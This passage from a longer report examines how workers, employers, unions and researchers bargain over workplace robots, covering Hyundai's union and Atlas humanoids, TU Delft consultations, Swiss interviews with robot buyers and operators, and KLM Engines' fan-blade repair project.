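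Workers could also lose pay while keeping their jobs. A large part of their wages comes from overtime and holiday work, and robots could reduce both, so the union wants a fixed monthly salary. In July the two sides agreed to commission a study of this system and then form a joint task force.

The union also fears that production will move to where the robots are. *현대차 노조 "노사 합의 없인 아틀라스 1대도 안 된다"* (Baek, 2026) reports its complaint that production has shifted to the Georgia plant, leaving two Korean plants short of work. The company plans to expand the Georgia plant from fewer than 100,000 cars a year to 500,000 by 2028. If robots make that plant cheaper to run, Hyundai has more reason to build cars there, and workers in Korea could lose their jobs even if no Atlas robots are used in Korean plants. A rule that keeps robots out of those plants can't prevent this, and the ministry's February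 guidelines treat overseas investment as a decision outside collective bargaining.

### Power over how the robot works

The committee clause and the August deal cover whether Hyundai brings in robots and what happens to people's jobs, but none of the reported terms gives workers power over how a robot operates. They don't settle who may slow an Atlas down, who may tell it to put a part elsewhere, or whether a worker who stops it has to make up the lost time.

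The ministry's guideline comes closest to giving the union a say, because it allows bargaining over safety measures when working methods change. Hyundai's union could use this to negotiate how many robots one attendant looks after and which workers learn to stop a humanoid without making it fall.

Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts have bargained over how far machines may act alone. Their six-year contract, which they ratified in February 2025, bans fully automated terminals and equipment but lets employers introduce partly automated machines with agreed job protections. This limit comes from a labour contract instead of a safety standard, and it protects a job whether or not the worker makes the crane safer. Employers therefore have good reason to resist such a rule where a machine works well unattended.

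The United Auto Workers, the main American car workers' union, is more concerned with who gains from the machines. Its president, Shawn Fain, told its convention in June 2026 that AI and robotics were a growing threat to manufacturing jobs. The union wants workers to share in the higher productivity, and guarantees that new technology won't simply mean fewer jobs, according to Carscoops' *The UAW Says AI Robots Are Coming For Auto Jobs*. These demands are not yet contract terms. General Motors says the roughly 50 collaborative robots at one of its Detroit plants improve safety and flexibility, but it recently laid off more than 1,000 workers who built electric vehicles.

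Hyundai's union can use next year's bargaining to raise how Atlas should operate. The robot is due to start work in Georgia the year after. If Hyundai's promise to share its progress covers how often the robots there stop, fall or need help, the union could propose limits based on that experience before any robots reach a Korean plant.

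## The Delft consultation: what workers, employers and unions said

Hyundai's union could stop the production lines when talks with the company went badly. Nothing was at stake in the talks that TU Delft researchers held with workers, employers and unions, because a university doesn't decide which robots a firm buys. The participants had less reason to exaggerate their demands than in wage talks, but no assurance that anyone would act on what they said.

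In spring 2020 TU Delft's rector, Tim van der Hagen, set up a "Vision Team" of scientists from several faculties to learn what people outside the university expected from robots. According to the university's *Robotics Vision Team*, the scientists spent about 15 months meeting workers, union representatives, drivers and children, and showed them the technologies they were working on. They discussed robots that enhance people's abilities, robots at work, and intelligent vehicles. The team turned the discussions into a documentary, a podcast and a set of cartoons.

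The Robots at Work group also involved employers, politicians and policy makers, and encouraged the parties to talk to each other. One participant, Bart Beima, told TU Delft that things get more complex when people used to working in a group work with a robot instead, because "a robot doesn't really talk back". He thought working with robots required completely different skills.

The group's podcast, "Career advice for Robots", is about what role robots will play at work and whether people should fear for their jobs. TU Delft lists one 41-minute episode under the Dutch title, *Carrière Advies voor Robots* (2023). Interviews by two of the group's researchers are better evidence of what each party thinks, because the researchers recorded whom they asked and how.

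### Seven interviews and a joint meeting

Madelaine Ley, a philosopher, and Claudia Werker, an economist, interviewed seven people in the Netherlands: a worker, a trade union representative, a representative of an owners' association, a manufacturer, a consultant, a politician and a student. A chapter of Ley's doctoral dissertation, *It's not (just) about the robots* (2024), describes the interviews, which they never published in a journal.

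The two researchers prepared questions but also followed whatever topics the interviewees raised. They then labeled the transcripts line by line with short phrases, such as "prioritization of profit" and "concern for worker wellbeing". In this approach, a form of grounded theory, researchers develop concepts from what people say instead of testing a theory chosen in advance.

The interviewees kept describing one another's behaviour, so Ley and Werker brought them together. They first held half-hour meetings with two smaller groups and found that the word "values" was too vague to get people talking. In the joint meeting they asked about goals and priorities instead. They might ask one participant why employers wanted robots, then ask another, "Do you think that's accurate?" Researchers can't check one party's assumptions about another this way in separate interviews.

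The chapter covers the decision to bring in robots in more detail than stop buttons, speed limits or who may take over from a robot, which it barely mentions. People in very different positions, from the student to business owners, felt pressure to adopt robots whether or not they clearly needed them. An owner who buys a robot because competitors have one has the formal power to decide but may feel unable to refuse. The owner can still choose which robot to buy, when to introduce it and on what terms.

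One interviewee described a robot so loud that the people working with it could no longer hear each other. They lost so much of the social side of their work that some left their jobs. A robot can have this effect even if it stays within every speed and force limit. The manufacturer could have built a quieter machine, and the employer could have tested it alongside the workers before installing it. The chapter mentions only one response by the workers, which was to quit, and quitting does not make the robot quieter.

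Ley and Werker recommend the philosopher Ibo van de Poel's method of breaking a value down into norms, and each norm into design requirements that an engineer can build to. In his example of a chicken coop, the value is animal welfare, one norm is ample space, and a resulting requirement is a minimum floor area. For the loud robot, the value might be contact between colleagues, and the norm might be that two people at neighbouring stations can talk without shouting. The requirement would be a maximum noise level in decibels at those stations, which a buyer could write into the contract.

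In another example, about skills, dairy farmers with robots often got more milk but did not use the data the machines collected. One participant blamed a lack of business training. Another suggested that workplaces had not changed enough before the robots arrived, since data from a robot are of little use to a business that keeps its other records on paper. A training course would solve only the first of these problems.

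The union and owners' representatives got on surprisingly well once they found that both put transparency first, as did all seven participants. Ley and Werker call such closeness "value proximity" and suggest that it makes people more willing to work together. But the agreement may not go very deep, because one representative explained the importance of transparency through workers' experiences and the other through owners'. A union might want to see redeployment plans months in advance, while an owner might mainly want staff to report problems openly. Hyundai's promise to share its progress also left open what transparency would mean in practice.

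The participants mostly suggested changes to the organisation instead of the machine. One proposed a "worker ambassador" who would explain to owners what workers were experiencing. The ambassador had to be a worker, not a manager, because colleagues would trust someone who did the same job. Another participant described a company that had begun to measure its workers' happiness as it automated. Under both ideas, owners would learn about problems but would not be obliged to solve them. Ley and Werker warn that talking about values can become "ethics-washing", in which an organisation claims to take ethical concerns seriously but does nothing about them.

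### Care, and whether robots get a fair hearing

Ley's own account of what workers need goes further than the interviews. *Care Ethics and the Future of Work* (Ley, 2023), which is also part of her dissertation, applies care ethics to factories, warehouses and shops. This branch of moral philosophy grew out of the psychologist Carol Gilligan's work in the 1980s. It starts from people's dependence on one another, whereas many other theories start from independent individuals with rights or interests.

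Ley argues that research on workplace robots focuses too narrowly on one worker and one machine. A robot also changes how workers relate to colleagues, to the company and to society. For example, a manager who used to talk to the packers every day might start relying on the robots' data about their work. The data could show a slow station but not that the packer there has a sore shoulder or no longer feels able to complain.

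She calls a relationship of this kind a "care gap" if it lacks any of five things that the political theorist Joan Tronto considers necessary for good care. Applied to the packer's shoulder, they are:

- Attentiveness: the manager notices that something is wrong.
- Responsibility: the manager accepts a duty to do something about it.
- Competence: the remedy actually works.
- Responsiveness: the packer can react to the remedy and influence it.
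- Solidarity: the arrangement respects justice, equality and freedom for everyone.

Ley also wants employers to treat fear or anger about a robot as information, because they may reveal that people don't feel secure or valued. She thinks physical care has to go beyond preventing accidents. An exoskeleton, a powered frame that a worker wears, can make lifting easier, but the worker may end up just as exhausted if the employer then expects more lifting per shift.

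Steven Umbrello, a philosopher in the same Delft department, welcomed Ley's article but found it one-sided. In *Emotions and Automation in a High-Tech Workplace* (Umbrello, 2023), he objects that it generally leaves out workplaces that robots have improved. He points to research that treats robots as aids to workers, not replacements, including Shneiderman's proposal to think of them as "supertools" that extend what people can do. He also says that Ley moves from the claim that people depend on each other to a claim about how they ought to treat each other. Philosophers call this the is/ought problem, because a fact alone doesn't establish a duty.

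Ley largely agreed in *Response to Emotions and Automation in a High-Tech Workplace* (2023). She welcomed more research on the benefits but warned that calling a robot a tool instead of a threat may be mere rhetoric and could help a company appear caring without changing anything. She admitted that her argument may rest on a mistake about the is/ought problem and said she needed to think further.

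Umbrello is right about the balance, since Ley mentions help with heavy lifting and dangerous tasks as possible benefits but gives them far less space than the harms. In the Amazon warehouses that Burtch and colleagues studied, robots were associated with fewer severe injuries but more minor ones, so describing either effect alone would mislead. Ley's warning about rhetoric is also fair, but it doesn't show that the benefits aren't real. Whether a robot helps depends on measurable things such as injuries, pace and pay, not on what the company calls it.

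The is/ought problem matters less for her practical advice, because an employer who already accepts some duty to look after staff can use the idea of a care gap without settling where that duty comes from. For questions of control, a bigger weakness is that Ley makes well-being a shared responsibility but doesn't say how to divide it. With the loud robot, the manufacturer and the employer could agree that both were responsible and still each wait for the other to act.

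The supermarket group Ahold Delhaize, which runs highly automated distribution centres, funded Ley's research. According to the article, its opinions are not necessarily those of the sponsor, and its critical tone doesn't suggest that the company softened it. However, the article describes complaints only from workers at Amazon and Walmart, and mentions Ahold Delhaize's centres only as an example of automation. This may simply reflect which companies journalists had written about.

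### Buyers and operators in two Swiss firms

Ley and Werker spoke to only one person from each group, so they couldn't tell a group's view from an individual's. Hostettler (2024), in *Using vs. Purchasing Industrial Robots*, compared two groups within the same kind of company. He interviewed 14 men at two Swiss metal-cutting firms, where robots load and unload machine tools. Six were managers or board members who had helped decide on buying robots, and eight were robot operators.

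Hostettler used laddering, a technique from marketing research. He showed each man pictures of a person, an industrial robot and a collaborative robot, all loading parts into a machine, and asked how they were alike or different in important ways. He followed each answer with questions such as "Why is that important to you?" An operator might begin with easy programming, move on to avoiding mistakes and end with peace of mind. The interviews took 25 to 40 minutes. He then counted how many people in each group mentioned each of 58 topics.

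| Topic | Buyers who raised it | Operators who raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Robots running unattended | 6 of 6 (100%) | 5 of 8 (62.5%) |
| Robots doing what people tell them | 4 of 6 (66.7%) | 5 of 8 (62.5%) |
| Lower costs | 5 of 6 (83.3%) | 4 of 8 (50%) |
| Less hard, repetitive work | 5 of 6 (83.3%) | 8 of 8 (100%) |
| Being able to plan reliably | 0 of 6 (0%) | 5 of 8 (62.5%) |
| Robots replacing jobs | 2 of 6 (33.3%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
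| Safety as a feature of the robot | 3 of 6 (50%) | 3 of 8 (37.5%) |
| Safety of employees | 4 of 6 (66.7%) | 3 of 8 (37.5%) |

The operators didn't want a robot that constantly needed them. One said it would be useless if it couldn't carry on by itself and he had to stand next to it. But they also wanted it to obey them, and another operator liked that it "only does what I tell him". These wishes don't conflict for a robot that repeats a fixed program, because the operator decides everything in advance and then leaves. They would conflict more for a humanoid whose learned software chooses its movements.

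The two groups differed more over how to use the time the robot saves. An operator was glad to lift less and preferred programming because "you need your brain for it". A manager pointed out that a robot pays for itself while "a worker continually costs money". If the firm has enough orders, the robot can load parts while the operator programs the next job, which suits them both. If orders fall, the manager has a reason to keep the robot and let the operator go.

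Participants didn't always worry about the subjects they raised. Several operators who mentioned job losses said they weren't worried, because a robot couldn't do their work. Buyers raised safety more often than operators did, but one manager said it wasn't even a point of discussion with suppliers, since "there is only 100%". Operators may have mentioned it less because they trusted the protection already in place.

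The percentages are less precise than they look because they come from only 14 men. If a man's role made no difference to whether he raised job losses, and eight of the 14 raised the subject, chance alone would produce a gap at least as wide as the one between 75% and 33.3% about 28% of the time. The equivalent figure is about 59% for employee safety and only about 3% for reliable planning, but among 58 topics a gap or two as unlikely as the last could still arise by chance.

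A sample of this size can show which concerns exist and how people connect them. Hostettler found no new topics in the last six interviews, so he had probably heard most of what experienced metalworkers at such firms would bring up. But the sample can't show that three-quarters of operators in general think about losing their jobs. Both firms already used robots, all the operators had worked with them for years, and most were trained craftsmen. Unskilled workers who only load parts would have more to lose, and none took part. No women took part either, whereas the machine operator at the Delft meeting was a woman, and the interviewers asked her about being a woman in a man's world.

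### From a board game to a repair shop

Delft researchers could follow up a consultation in a workplace at KLM Engines, the airline's engine repair business. The project was part of Brightsky, a government-backed programme on automating aircraft maintenance, and involved FRAIM, a Delft research centre for robots at work. In the master's thesis *Human-centered robotisation at KLM Engines*, Horstink (2022) aimed to help the company use robots in ways that fitted the values of everyone involved.

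Horstink criticises the common practice of giving robots every task they can do faster than a person. If a robot inspected a part faster than a mechanic but packed boxes more slowly, the mechanic would end up packing boxes. Giving robots the dull, dirty and dangerous tasks sounds better, but she notes that some people enjoy the challenge of a dangerous task.

Horstink began by mapping who had a lot of power over the company or a strong interest in it, then brought the most important of these people together. They discussed their needs and drew up a shared vision of what improving the work should mean. In further sessions, employees described what made their jobs meaningful. Horstink found that the parties were unaware where their values agreed or clashed, and that they lacked the knowledge to judge what robots could do and how robots would affect them.

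This finding matters because people may argue about aims that the other side doesn't have. For example, a mechanic might assume that managers want robots in order to cut jobs, when the managers are mainly worried about a shortage of mechanics. The finding also limits what a survey can learn by asking people what they want, because they can't reliably say how much control they want over a robot if they don't know what it can do.

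Horstink therefore designed a game in which the parties try out different ways of using robots and explore the consequences for each other. She tested it with them and revised it. Such a test can show whether people understand the game and find it useful, but not whether playing it leads a company to make better decisions.

Later work at the company allows a more direct check. In *Robotondersteuning voor Reparatiewerk bij KLM Engine Services*, Mol, Ianniello and colleagues (2024) describe how they looked for ways to help mechanics repair titanium fan blades. The mechanics file away damage by hand, which takes years of experience because the damage is hard to see and always in a different place. The work is also heavy and makes some of them ill. The researchers spent days following mechanics, and in October 2022 they brought a robot arm to the workshop. About ten employees came to see it,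 suggested uses and explained why some kinds of help would be unwelcome or impractical.

The researchers then built a simplified version of the task in a laboratory to compare four ways of dividing control:

| Who guides the tool | Who presses it down | What the worker does |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | Worker | The whole task, with the robot following |
| Worker | Robot | Chooses where to grind, without the heavy pushing |
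| Robot | Worker | Supplies the force where the robot goes |
| Robot | Robot | Watches and steps in when the robot makes a mistake |

Mol and colleagues expect workers to feel more in control and more satisfied if the robot takes over the physical effort and they still make the decisions, as in the second row. The experiments were still under way in October 2024, so this remains a prediction. In the last row, the worker has the watching role that Bainbridge warned about.

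One mechanic's idea is the best evidence that consultation can change a plan. For years he had been thinking about a mechanical aid that needed no robot. The roboticists at first considered it less interesting scientifically and overlooked it, even though he was already helping them design the robot arm. The team recognised that his idea could be a big improvement at a reasonable cost only when innovation specialists joined a later visit. The team then developed both devices so that the mechanics could compare them. A robot might still handle more types of blade than the mechanical aid.

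The researchers listened at length to this mechanic, but mostly about the solution they had come to study. Easing the pain in his shoulders would meet his need, but it would not necessarily give roboticists the new findings about robots that they need. The consultation was a success in this case, but it also showed why it matters who leads one.

It is less clear how much the mechanics will decide in the end. Mol and colleagues say that the mechanics had come to believe they would play a decisive part, but describe no rule that guarantees this. KLM Engineering & Maintenance's *E&M and innovation* reported in 2024 that the company was still developing and testing the robot arm. It also described a mechanic with shoulder problems who felt less strain when using the arm, which is encouraging but is one employee's experience in a company publication.

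FRAIM has since tried to give workers' opinions more weight. It promised no particular technology for an eight-month pilot with KLM and Schiphol airport on the strain of handling baggage. TU Delft's *Our projects* explains that success depended on whether everyone gained confidence in the way of working, starting with the baggage hall employees. If they had lost confidence, the partnership was supposed to end, though the robots could still have come from another supplier.

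Researchers from Delft and the University of Twente have also organised workshops on worker-robot relations at an academic conference. Zaga, Lupetti, Forster and colleagues, in *1st International Workshop on Worker-Robot Relations* (2024), list ten accepted papers, including one on designing automated buses with drivers and union organisers and another on preventing workers from becoming harmfully attached to robots. The organisers also asked how to deal with differences in power between academics and workers, a problem the KLM mechanic's experience illustrates. All six listed speakers came from universities or from RoboHouse, the Delft organisation that founded FRAIM.

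*Third International Workshop on Worker-Robot Relations* (Tabone, Lusi and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise planned for the third workshop, in Edinburgh in 2026, in which participants invent detailed future workplaces. So far the workshops have produced papers, questions and methods for other researchers, but no change at a particular workplace has been reported.

### What each party wants

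The table lists the interests from the Delft and Swiss interviews, the KLM project, and the cases on delivery robots, factory arms, humanoids, law and bargaining.

| Party | What it wants from autonomy | What control it wants | Where it clashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | Less heavy and repetitive work, and time for skilled tasks | A predictable robot, and influence over pace and conditions | With employers who use the time saved to cut jobs or raise targets |
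| Employers | Output around the clock with little supervision | The final decision on buying robots and on staffing | With workers and unions over jobs and early information |
| Unions | Higher productivity from which members benefit | Early access to plans, and agreement before jobs change | With employers over who decides |
| Manufacturers | Robots that many customers can use with little help | Fixed safety limits that users can't loosen | With workers who need to move or adjust a robot on the spot |
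| Lawmakers | Competitive firms and fewer injuries | Duties that an authority can check | With manufacturers over cost, and with unions over gaps in protection |
| Researchers | New knowledge about what robots can do | Freedom to choose the problem they study | With workers who would be better served by a simpler tool |

Each row simplifies a range of views. A craftsman who would like to program robots and a packer whose job a robot could take are both workers, but they may want opposite things. Ley similarly points out that the savings, friendships and plans of the person beside the loud robot all affect what the noise means to them.

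Swiss operators and buyers both value robots that can run unattended, so the parties don't disagree much about that. They clash mostly over who benefits from it and who can change the arrangement afterwards. This fits Eurofound's case studies, which traced the effects of robots on workers largely to management's choices.

### Who was missing, and what talk can't do

Ley and Werker found their seven participants through professional networks, so they probably reached people who were already interested in robots. Only one was there as a worker. The people who had quit because of the loud robot were not there, and someone else told their story. The participants also included no integrator, safety inspector or maintenance worker, although most of the deaths Layne counted happened during maintenance. A maintenance worker might well have raised the questions about stopping and restarting robots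 that are missing from the chapter.

The Vision Team does not seem to have changed any employer's decision. In TU Delft's *Response of the Rector Magnificus*, Van der Hagen praised the participants' enthusiasm and called for more such conversations, but he named no robot, purchase or rule that would change as a result. The project's purpose was to inform public debate and keep researchers from designing in isolation, so it would be unfair to call it a failure for this reason. It may have influenced the researchers' later work, including the projects at KLM, though nobody has traced such an effect.

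Consultation can also be used to persuade workers rather than learn from them. Hostettler suggests that his findings will help robot suppliers sell to managers and managers convince operators to accept robots. This can be harmless if the robot is good for the operators. But a manager who learns that operators value peace of mind could either reprogram the robot to be more predictable or merely advertise it as calming.

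Unlike consultation, a right to refuse doesn't depend on the employer's goodwill. Suppose the workers had complained about the loud robot before it went into regular use. Whether a university ran the consultation or the law required it, the employer could have listened and then switched the robot on anyway. If the robot had needed the workers' consent, as Hyundai's union demanded for humanoids, it would have stayed off until the manufacturer made it quieter or the two sides agreed on something else.

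Letting workers veto a robot has drawbacks. At KLM, a mechanic who enjoys filing blades by hand might vote against a robot arm that would let a colleague with bad shoulders keep working. A veto also only blocks what someone else has proposed. The mechanical aid came out of conversations in the workshop, and a right to reject the robot arm would not have produced it.

An employer could get some of the benefits of both by making commitments before a trial begins. KLM could let the mechanics use the robot arm and the mechanical aid for a month each, then have them vote in secret on which they prefer. If it bought the device that most of them had rejected, it would have to explain why in writing and repeat the vote after six months. The company would still make the final decision, but everyone in the workshop would know if it ignored the vote.
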